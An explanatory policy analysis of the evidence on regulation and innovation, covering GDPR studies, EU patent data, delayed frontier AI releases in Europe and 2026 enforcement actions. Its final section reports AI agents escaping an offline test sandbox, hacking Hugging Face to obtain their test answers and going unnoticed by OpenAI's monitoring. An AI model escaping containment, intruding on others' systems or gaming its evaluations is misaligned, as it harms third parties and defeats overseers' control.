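The savings from automation should matter most to smaller developers. Halving the compliance cost estimated by The Future Society would save 0.7% of the cost of the €61 million model and less than 0.04% for the €1.99 billion one. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that regulators would need to automate too. Once a company can produce a thousand pages of safety documents for almost nothing, a small office will not be able to read them all unaided.

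## Studies of innovation before and after regulation

Cost estimates predict what a rule will do, but economists can also study rules already in force to see whether firms invented less, invested less or launched fewer products than they otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so every such study needs a stand-in for that outcome, and most disputes about the results are about the choice of stand-in.

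Studies usually rely on a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some firms or places but not to similar ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a European law takes effect and the number of start-ups raising money each month falls from 100 to 90 in Europe while it rises from 100 to 110 in the United States. Europe's number fell by 10, but the estimated loss is 20 if we assume that Europe would otherwise have grown as the United States did. This method, called difference in differences, gives the wrong estimate if something else affects the two places differently at the same time, or if the law also affects the comparison place.

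When no single country resembles the one under study, researchers can build a comparison country from a weighted mix of others, a method called synthetic control. A computer picks the weights (70% United States and 30% Japan, say) so that the mix tracks the real country as closely as possible in the years before the law. If the two diverge after the law, the gap is the estimated effect. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers repeat the exercise for the other countries as though each had passed the law.

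### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council, which is a staff body with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It must also have a health and safety committee and a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen asked whether firms avoid growing to that size and therefore invent less. They matched tax records for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 with the patents those firms filed.

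The share of firms that file patents climbs steadily with size until just below 50 employees, where it dips. Firms of that size might be unusual for some other reason, so Aghion and colleagues ran a stronger test on 20,640 exporting manufacturers. They worked out how much foreign demand for each firm's products had grown for reasons outside the firm's control. Growing demand generally led to more patents two years later, but the increase was much smaller among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

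They then fitted an economic model to these patterns. It implies that the rule acts like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

The evidence for the dip is strong. The 5.7% estimate depends on more assumptions, because most of it comes from lower innovation at firms already above the size threshold, which the model treats as paying the tax on everything they earn. A cost that grows with the firm fits a works council whose budget is a share of payroll, but it fits an incident report poorly, since a report costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue little more than it costs one with $1 billion. The sample also starts with firms of 10 to 100 staff and leaves out France's largest companies.

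The rule discouraged only incremental inventions. The number of heavily cited patents did not fall, nor did the number with unusually novel text. A firm with 49 employees will apparently accept a works council for a big improvement but not for a small one. The lost 5.7% of patents was therefore probably worth less than an average 5.7% of French patents.

California's heavier duties also begin at a threshold of $500 million in revenue, but even if they cost 1% of revenue, a generous estimate, a developer near the threshold has little reason to stop growing. Developers can adjust training computation more easily than revenue. If they were dodging the 10^26 threshold, their models would cluster just below it, as French firms cluster just below 50 employees. Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models used far less than 10^26 operations, which suggests more efficient training instead.

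### The missing apps

Most of the evidence on digital rules concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It limits how firms collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and could enforce it from 25 May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had shrunk by about a third. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

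The departures did little harm to users, since the apps that left had only about 3.3% of the market. The drop in launches matters more, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as launches overall. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%.

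Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their study of the GDPR's effect on apps had no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They conclude that the GDPR affected apps worldwide, but the same numbers would also appear if the law had little to do with the exits.

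Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that Google itself removed many of the apps. In December 2017 the company announced a new minimum technical requirement, and in 2018 it began removing apps that nobody had updated, for the first time in its store's ten years. On a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect and nearly as many before.

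Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave the store within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the regulation or Google's removals could explain the difference. The best direct evidence is their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven of whom had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs. That shows a real effect, though probably not one large enough to explain the loss of a third of the store's apps.

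The fall in launches is harder to dismiss because launches also halved in Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. But on both platforms the decline began before the law took effect. Developers may have seen the GDPR coming, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. The 32% loss is calculated on the assumption that the law caused the whole decline and that the decline will last. It also leaves out any value people place on privacy, which improved a little. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards.

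### Where the investors went

The United States offers a rough control group for studying GDPR's effect on venture capital. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared EU and US deals from July 2017 to September 2018 and found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU, relative to the US, after the law took effect. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

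Comparing Europe with the US can exaggerate the damage to Europe. If investors move ten deals from Europe to the US, Europe loses ten, but the gap between the two grows by twenty. INFORMS reports similar results from comparing Europe with the rest of the world excluding the US, which makes this less of a concern.

Some of the same economists later studied which investors had pulled back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. American investors also became more likely to join a deal behind a European lead investor. This fits the idea that the law made start-ups harder to judge from a distance. An investor in California could not easily tell whether a Berlin start-up's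 product was legal, and a local partner could help.

These studies measure funding, which is only an indirect measure of invention. A start-up that loses its American investor may find a European one, and losing a business that depended on data its users would have refused to share may do little harm. The fall was also steep, at 30.3%, among companies less than three years old. The results are therefore more relevant to young firms that build products on AI models than to the developers of the largest models, whose investors can afford extensive legal advice.

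### Do rules entrench large firms?

A rule can favour large firms by imposing costs that small firms struggle to pay, and also by changing which firms customers choose. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines how customers' choices had this effect after the GDPR.

Websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics, video and social media buttons. Under the GDPR, each vendor that handles visitors' data is a legal risk to the site. Throughout 2018, Johnson and colleagues visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

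One week after the law took effect, sites had reduced their ties with vendors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Vendors belonging to Google and Facebook accounted for most of that increase. A leading vendor can gain market share even as it loses customers. If it goes from 60 websites to 55 while its small rivals together go from 40 to 30 (invented figures), its share rises from 60% to about 65%. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even sites that served audiences outside the EU and had no duty to comply reduced their ties with vendors.

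By the end of 2018, the overall effect had disappeared. It lasted only among advertising vendors, the group regulators criticised most. Concentration in that group first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% above its old level at the end of the year. Sites were also still using 6% fewer of these vendors than before the law.

Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so even after the rebound to the May 2018 level, they may have had fewer than normal growth would have produced. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities reported that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Sites may also have dropped vendors because they feared fines and taken them back when none came. If so, the law's intended effect and its unwanted side effect both depended on sites expecting enforcement, and both lasted longest where regulators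 were watching.

This mechanism could operate in AI even though the state laws' revenue thresholds spare small developers the expense of complying. A cautious customer, such as a hospital, might still choose a large developer because a published safety framework and a yearly audit make it look legally safer. A small competitor would then lose the contract even though it had no compliance costs. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

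The size of fines may matter too. Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, so even a little European business can bring a large fine. The EU AI Act also bases fines on worldwide revenue. If this explanation is right, the developers with the fewest European customers have the most reason to stay out of Europe.

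Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that the wider literature mostly documents harm to firms, alongside some real gains in privacy. Johnson also warns that the law changes what researchers can observe. A website that stops tracking visitors who refuse consent will record fewer visits even if just as many people come.

### Patents after three European laws

In July 2026 the London School of Economics published *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), which directly challenges the view that European rules suppress innovation. The paper uses a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare the years before and after three packages of rules: the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a climate programme that the EU announced in December 2019.

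| Package | Patents counted | Years compared | Growth in EU | Growth in US | Growth in rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 with 2019–22 | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | 2016–18 with 2019–21 | 20.2% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | 2016–20 with 2021 | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |

EU patenting did not fall after any of the three rules, and Tomić and Dragičević take this as evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim. This is an easy test to pass, because a rule can do considerable damage without causing a decline when a field is growing everywhere. After the GDPR, the EU filed 17% fewer privacy patents than it would have if it had matched American growth. EU patenting also grew more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world in all three cases.

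The AI figures provide almost no evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the only "after" year is 2021, when the European Commission had just proposed the law. The EU adopted it in 2024, and the AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Much of the research behind the 2021 applications must have started before the proposal. At most, the comparison shows that the prospect of a law did not deter inventors within a few months.

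Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. A company that applies for one has to publish its invention, and developers often prefer to keep their training methods secret. Some publish their research without patenting it. A developer could therefore greatly improve its models without filing anything. A count of applications also gives a trivial adjustment the same weight as a breakthrough.

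For the other two packages, the patents counted cover technologies that the rules should encourage. Firms need encryption to comply with a privacy law and clean energy to meet climate targets. Critics of the GDPR expect it to harm apps, advertising and services that run on personal data, but the patent count excludes these. Growth in security patents would support the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that rules prompt some kind of invention, but it would not show whether the critics are right.

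Tomić and Dragičević found that the EU's post-GDPR shortfall reversed when they counted only high-quality patents, which grew by 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the US. But their filter keeps applications with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. It would include a team from Paris, Munich and Milan but exclude one from Boston, Seattle and Austin. Some of the apparent improvement in quality may therefore reflect growing cooperation between neighbouring countries.

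They also used synthetic control, which compares a place with a weighted mix of others. For the GDPR, the mix that best matched the EU was 70% United States and 30% Japan, and the EU's privacy-technology share ended up 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix. When they repeated the exercise for eleven other countries, two showed a larger fall, so the result could easily be chance. Even the largest fall of the twelve would not have been convincing, because it would have had a one-in-twelve probability of ranking first by chance, and researchers usually want one in twenty or less.

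#### Was subsidy doing the work?

The Green Deal and the AI Act came with large amounts of public spending. Tomić and Dragičević could not separate the effect of the rules from that of the spending because the correlation between the two was above 0.95. They therefore present both results as the combined effect of the rules and the spending.

The GDPR had no matching subsidy, and it is the only case in which the EU fell behind the US on the full count. This is consistent with subsidies driving the better results elsewhere, although a single case cannot prove it. Subsidies are unlikely to explain the AI results, because the EU adopted its €43 billion Chips Act in 2023, two years after the patents in question. AI patenting roughly doubled in both the EU and the rest of the world in the same period, so a global boom explains the figures better than anything European governments did.

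#### The 2% figure

Tomić and Dragičević studied research intensity, the share of national income that a country spends on research and development, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attribute 1.7% of the gap between the EU and the US to stricter regulation, with a margin of error from −4.0% to 9.7%. They attribute 51% of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries and 34% to public research spending.

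The full list of causes adds up to more than 150%, so the percentages are not shares of a single total. Public research spending is also part of the total it is supposed to explain. More importantly, the regulation figure rests on an OECD index of product-market rules, which rates general barriers to competition such as business licences and state ownership, not privacy or AI law. Some of the other causes are also partly legal, because capital markets stay fragmented when 27 countries have different rules on investment and insolvency. The 2% is reasonable evidence that ordinary business regulation explains little of the gap, but it does not estimate how much the GDPR or the AI Act contributes.

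Tomić and Dragičević add that the gap widened gradually, from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, and did not widen faster when any of the three packages arrived. Their own averages contradict this. The gap averaged 0.80 points in 2015–17, about the same as a decade earlier, and 1.22 points in 2019–22, so nearly all of the widening came in the years around and after the GDPR. This timing does not show that the law caused the widening, since European research intensity kept rising and most of the change came from a surge in American spending, from 2.78% to 3.41% of national income. But the widening was not steady, so the trend cannot be used to rule out an effect from the GDPR.

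### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2024 that the choice between digital regulation and innovation is false. Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology to other causes. Different languages and national laws make it hard for a start-up to expand across the continent. Investors have less money to offer, harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks, and the United States has done more to attract talented people from abroad.

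According to Jia and colleagues, venture capital investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of national income in the EU and 0.7% in the US. Since 2013 the US has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. The timing also supports Bradford's argument, because Europe already trailed in research spending in 2005, 13 years before the GDPR became enforceable.

The evidence on talent is weaker. Tomić and Dragičević dispute that Europe has a brain drain, on the grounds that European companies own more AI patents by inventors in America than American companies own by inventors in Europe. The difference was between 22 and 47 patents a year from 2018 to 2022. But the records show where inventors live, so the comparison can't show how many people left Europe. A French researcher who moves to San Francisco counts as an inventor in America.

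Structural causes and regulation can also make each other worse. European start-ups need American investors because Europe has so few large funds, and American investors were the ones who clearly pulled back after the GDPR. The same law might have done less harm in a country with plenty of its own capital. This is a reason to expect a California law to affect investment less than a similar EU law would. But Bradford's argument does not show that European rules are harmless, because a rule that explains very little of a large gap can still do more harm than good.

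### Uncertainty about the rules

Firms may care more about whether a rule is clear than how strict it is. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a research review for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) found mixed evidence on the effects of regulation but consistent evidence that uncertainty about rules delays or reduces investment. This is what we would expect if firms can wait for clearer rules before investing.

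The review's best example comes from medical devices. The first device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the American approval process than the devices that follow it. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because regulators need time to understand a new kind of device. But the delay shrinks when they publish objective guidance, so part of it must come from unclear requirements. Other studies in the review, such as one on uncertainty about monetary policy, are less relevant to AI law.

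Uncertainty may also affect what firms invent. After the GDPR, some firms moved from radical new products to small improvements, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think confusion about how to comply was partly responsible. The French labour rule instead discouraged small improvements and left radical inventions unaffected. This is probably because the French rule burdened firms that grew past a known threshold, which was worthwhile only for a big idea, while the GDPR made unfamiliar uses of data legally suspect. A broad duty to reduce "systemic risk" resembles the GDPR in this respect, and it could weigh most heavily on a model with abilities that nobody has assessed before.

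Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen call uncertainty "far more disruptive" than regulation itself. The research they describe shows that uncertainty does harm more reliably than rules do, but it does not quite establish their claim, because none of the studies measures the two on the same scale. They are also hard to separate, since a new law usually creates both rules and uncertainty. When American investors retreated from European start-ups in 2018, they were reacting to the cost of the GDPR and to doubts about its meaning.

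Large firms seem to cope better with regulation. In one study covering 61 countries, companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while big providers of IT services showed no significant decline.

Opponents of regulation can create uncertainty too. President Trump's executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and until judges or Congress settle the matter, developers cannot know which of those laws will survive. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order may hold back American innovation. Lax enforcement also creates uncertainty. For two and a half years after the GDPR took effect, websites had to guess which uses of vendors were legal, because no regulator had penalised any of them. If regulators had issued a few early, well-explained decisions,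 the rest of the industry would have known what was legal.

### From apps and start-ups to frontier developers

Most of the firms in these studies were small: French companies with a few dozen employees, app developers, and start-ups in their first years. Fixed costs are a much smaller burden for a frontier developer, so its inventions are unlikely to fall by 5.7% or its funding by 26%.

The GDPR also differs from a duty to publish a safety framework because it restricted the use of data that firms needed to earn money. Of the German app developers who relied on advertising, 38% told Janßen and colleagues that their revenue had fallen. The AI Office's power to restrict a model or have it withdrawn would also take away something a company needs to earn money, but none of these studies covers such a power.

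The findings on market concentration are probably the most applicable to frontier AI, because they depend on how cautious customers are, not on the supplier's size. The findings on uncertainty should apply more to businesses that build on frontier models than to laboratories in a tight race, which risk falling behind if they wait.

Statistical methods will be of limited help in studying the developers themselves because there are only a handful of them. Nearly all sell in both California and the EU, which leaves no similar group outside the rules for comparison. Even if a law applied to just one of six comparable developers, that developer would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first by coincidence in a test like Tomić and Dragičević's. To learn how enforcement affects these companies, researchers will have to examine particular decisions, such as why a company held back a model or changed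 a safeguard.

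## Records of delayed and withheld model releases

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes closest to examining such decisions. It records when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released their models in different countries, covering 375 releases of large language models from June 2018 to May 2026. Because it concerns frontier developers, it is more direct evidence of friction than the studies of apps and start-ups.

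### 375 releases in three markets

The researchers used US releases as their baseline and recorded which models reached the EU or the UK later or not at all. For each delayed or missing release, they searched public sources for the most likely main cause. They call these judgements tentative, and other causes may also have contributed.

Of the 375 models in the study, 11% were released later in the EU than in the US or not at all, and 7% in the UK. Those shares come to about 41 and 26 cases, close to the study's total of 68, so a model that came late to both markets appears to count twice. The 68 cases are then out of 750 possible releases, two for each model. The researchers attributed 56 cases, or 7.5% of possible releases, mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three are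 in neither group.

| | EU | UK | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible releases | 375 | 375 | 750 |
| Late or absent | about 41 (11%) | about 26 (7%) | 68 (9.1%) |
| Mainly because of regulation | about 30 to 41 (8–11%) | about 15 to 26 (4–7%) | 56 (7.5%) |

The ranges in the last row follow from the totals. For example, if regulation caused all 26 British cases, it must have caused about 30 of the EU cases.

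Regulation caused 82% of the delays and held up 7.5% of releases. Both figures are accurate, but the first sounds far worse. Press coverage can also overstate the finding. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that the rules were stalling the adoption of AI. The researchers did not measure adoption, which can be slow even when a model has been on sale for a year.

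Of the four companies, Meta had the highest rates of delayed or withheld releases, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so it probably has more to lose from those limits than a company without a social network.

Products that handle images, sound or live video faced greater barriers than text products. For example, OpenAI launched live video and screen sharing in ChatGPT in the US in December and brought them to the EU later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unlocks video and screen sharing for ChatGPT in Europe*. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) called the growing list of late launches a troubling trend.

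The GovAI researchers found that delays generally became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. They suggest this happened because the companies became more commercial and better at compliance, and because regulators clarified how privacy law applies to these models.

Europeans have also rarely had to wait for the best model available. The researchers identified the top-ranked model at each point in time using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European programmers could still build products on that model from the first day, because Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the US at the same time.

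### How far to trust the stated causes

The only public explanation for a late release often comes from the company that held it back. A company that wants lighter rules benefits from blaming them for a delay, and it may prefer that explanation to admitting that it ran short of chips. If half of the 56 cases attributed to regulation had commercial causes, regulation would have held up 3.7% of releases instead of 7.5%. The count of regulatory cases could also be too low, since a company in talks with a regulator may prefer not to disclose them.

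Even a sincere explanation for a delay can be hard to interpret. In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the law cited for each of several delays: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. None of the AI Act's obligations applied until February 2025. OpenAI may have been preparing for them, or the Act may have been shorthand for a more general caution about Europe. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of the delays in their data.

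Comparing the EU with the UK depends less on what companies say. The two have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the UK had about 15 fewer late or missing releases. The UK is also the smaller market, so a company with too few staff or chips to launch everywhere would have reason to put the EU first. The researchers think the gap is likely due to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to training and running language models.

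Language could also explain some of the gap, because a product that works only in English is ready for Britain before it is ready for France. But it can't explain the whole gap if the researchers classified the cases correctly. They found only nine cases whose main cause wasn't regulation, and even if all nine were in the EU, several of the 15 would remain.

The two proposed causes have different remedies. Less aggressive enforcement might bring models to Europe sooner but weaken privacy. Quicker guidance would shorten the wait without reducing regulators' power to punish violations, which fits the Brookings review's finding that unclear rules reliably delay investment.

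Measuring Europe's delays against US release dates overstates the effect of European rules, because American companies often launch at home first for other reasons. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, in the US in January 2025. It extended Operator to countries including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the UK on 21 February, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025), and to the EU on 13 March. EU users waited about seven weeks after the US launch, but only 20 days longer than users in Japan or Brazil. Switzerland, which is not an EU member, also waited until 13 March, so the delay covered more countries than EU law required.

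### What a late release costs

A late release in Europe postpones access to a model that has already been built and is in use elsewhere. The delay directly disadvantages Europeans who would have used the model sooner and European businesses whose foreign competitors already have it. Lost European sales could reduce what a developer spends on its next model, but a few weeks' delay to one release in ten is unlikely to have much effect on a company that sells worldwide.

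A count of releases does not measure even the direct loss to users very well, because a minor update counts as much as a major new model. If each of the 41 late or missing releases in the EU had been delayed by 71 days, as Claude 3 Opus was, the average delay over all 375 releases would be about eight days. The true loss to users could be much higher, because some models never arrived, or lower, because users often had a similar model from another company.

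The study also leaves out what Europeans gained from the wait. They benefited if a company used the time to remove personal data or add a way to refuse consent, but gained very little if its lawyers spent it waiting for a regulator to reply. Privacy rules can also delay tools that protect users. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta vice president as saying that European regulation "can sometimes slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools".

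Some regulatory delays would not appear in the data. If a developer finished a model in March but held back its launch everywhere until April to complete the documents that the EU requires, Americans and Europeans would get the model on the same day. The study would record no delay, although the rule made everyone wait a month. This gap matters most for the AI Act's duties on frontier models, because a developer needs only one safety evaluation and one set of technical documents per model and may well finish them before launching anywhere. Delays caused by privacy law are easier to see in the data because a company can switch off a feature in one region.

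For the same reason, the study cannot show whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois delay releases. Any delay they cause would move the American release date, which is the baseline.

John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delays to model access when they design and apply AI rules. The evidence supports this modest request, but it would not support repealing a rule because of the delays alone, since the study doesn't measure the rules' benefits.

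### Delays since August 2026

The study's data cover only the first ten months of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and end before enforcement began, so the lack of delays caused by the Act is weak evidence about whether enforcement will delay releases.

Compliance was also incomplete. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training content. When the AI Office's powers began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that many of the existing summaries were very hard to find. A developer that releases a model without a required document is not delayed by the requirement, so an absence of delays can mean either that a duty takes little work to meet or that companies are ignoring it.

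Several prominent products have come late to the EU since then. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported that by mid-October, Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots had all launched in the US but were largely unavailable in the EU. Marketplace pointed to the EU's rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. These laws might apply, but that doesn't show which of them held back a particular product.

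Dots are AI agents that work around the clock on their own computers in the cloud and connect to a user's email, calendar and other services. OpenAI introduced them in late September but did not open them to European subscribers on its Plus and Pro plans until 2 December, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). The Czech news site Lupa.cz, in *OpenAI konečně v Česku spouští očekávanou novinku*, attributed the wait to privacy and data-handling requirements.

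The delay for Europeans was smaller than it looked. OpenAI did not generally open dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan until 2 December, so Europeans on that plan waited no longer than Americans. Europeans on the Pro plan waited about two months longer, but OpenAI said it had made dots faster and more reliable in the meantime.

Apple's delay is more serious because it has no end date. In June 2026 the company announced Siri AI, a much more capable version of its assistant, and said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. This was the second time Apple had delayed its AI features in Europe. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported Apple's complaint that regulators had rejected every proposal it made. The assistant launched in September, including in the UK but not in the EU or China (ITPro, *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to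 Siri*).

The law in dispute is the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology platforms open their systems to competitors. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) reports Apple's argument that the Act would force it to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to a phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases, and that attackers could hijack those assistants. Apple offered to build an intermediary that would give rivals safer access, and wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing the intermediary in over 18 months.

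The European Commission refused Apple's request for an exemption. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to withhold Siri AI "is Apple's and Apple's only", according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. He said that nothing in the Act stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had asked for the exemption instead of looking for a way to comply.

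Both accounts can be accurate. The law lets Apple launch Siri AI if rivals get comparable access, and Apple would rather not launch on those terms. A researcher asked to name one main cause could reasonably choose either regulation or Apple's decision, and some of GovAI's 56 cases may be ambiguous in the same way.

Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, where the GDPR and the AI Act apply just as they do to phones, so those two laws are unlikely to explain the delay on iPhones. PhoneArena suspects that Apple is really worried about losing iPhone users to rival assistants. If so, the delay results from competition policy and is weak evidence against safety rules for frontier developers.

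Dots and Siri AI are products built on models. Dots, for example, run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced on 3 September, weeks before it introduced the agents. An assistant that reads a person's messages and acts in their name raises more questions about privacy and access than a chatbot does, so such products may take longer to release even if the models behind them arrive on time. The reported reasons for these two delays concern privacy and competition, not the AI Act's safety duties.

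One European delay affected officials' access to a model rather than a consumer launch. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had raised alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks, to selected companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model. In this case, the developer's own restrictions kept European officials out. On 10 September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for the company's strongest model. The GovAI researchers think that American national security concerns, which had already led to export controls that made Anthropic withdraw models, may now be a greater barrier to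 European access than regulation.

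## The first enforcement actions and what they revealed

The Commission's long wait for access to Anthropic's model showed how little officials can do when a company's cooperation is voluntary. Officials have since begun to use their legal powers. In August 2026 the Commission sent formal requests for information to about 30 AI companies, and in November California sued OpenAI.

Enforcement is a real check on a developer if it reveals information the developer would have kept private, changes the developer's behavior or imposes a penalty large enough to matter. By early December 2026, these two efforts had revealed a little new information and led to no penalties, and it was hard to tell whether they had changed anyone's behavior.

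### The Hugging Face incident

Both efforts followed an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

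Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July and reports that the agents were trying to get the answers to their own test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed around 17,600 actions. There is no sign of injuries or of damage to the other models and datasets that Hugging Face's customers use.

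OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI's own monitoring had not alerted it. The company announced the incident on 21 July, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

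At the end of July, officials in Brussels told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately of incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The EU's requirement to report serious incidents may therefore have had some effect before anyone could enforce it, although both companies knew that fines would become possible on 2 August.

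After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review, which no regulator had ordered. This benefit of publicity would not appear in a count of fines and lawsuits.

### From investigation to lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Fifteen states had also joined a public demand for transparency, announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*,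 but such a demand does not oblige a company to answer.

California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the incident. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

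The two sides describe the weeks in between very differently. Bonta calls OpenAI's response to his subpoenas "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knows of. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the state.

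OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is the company's own and covers losses of control of any kind, so it does not mean 80 cyberattacks. The disclosure matters because readers of OpenAI's July announcement could not have known whether the Hugging Face attack was isolated or one of many.

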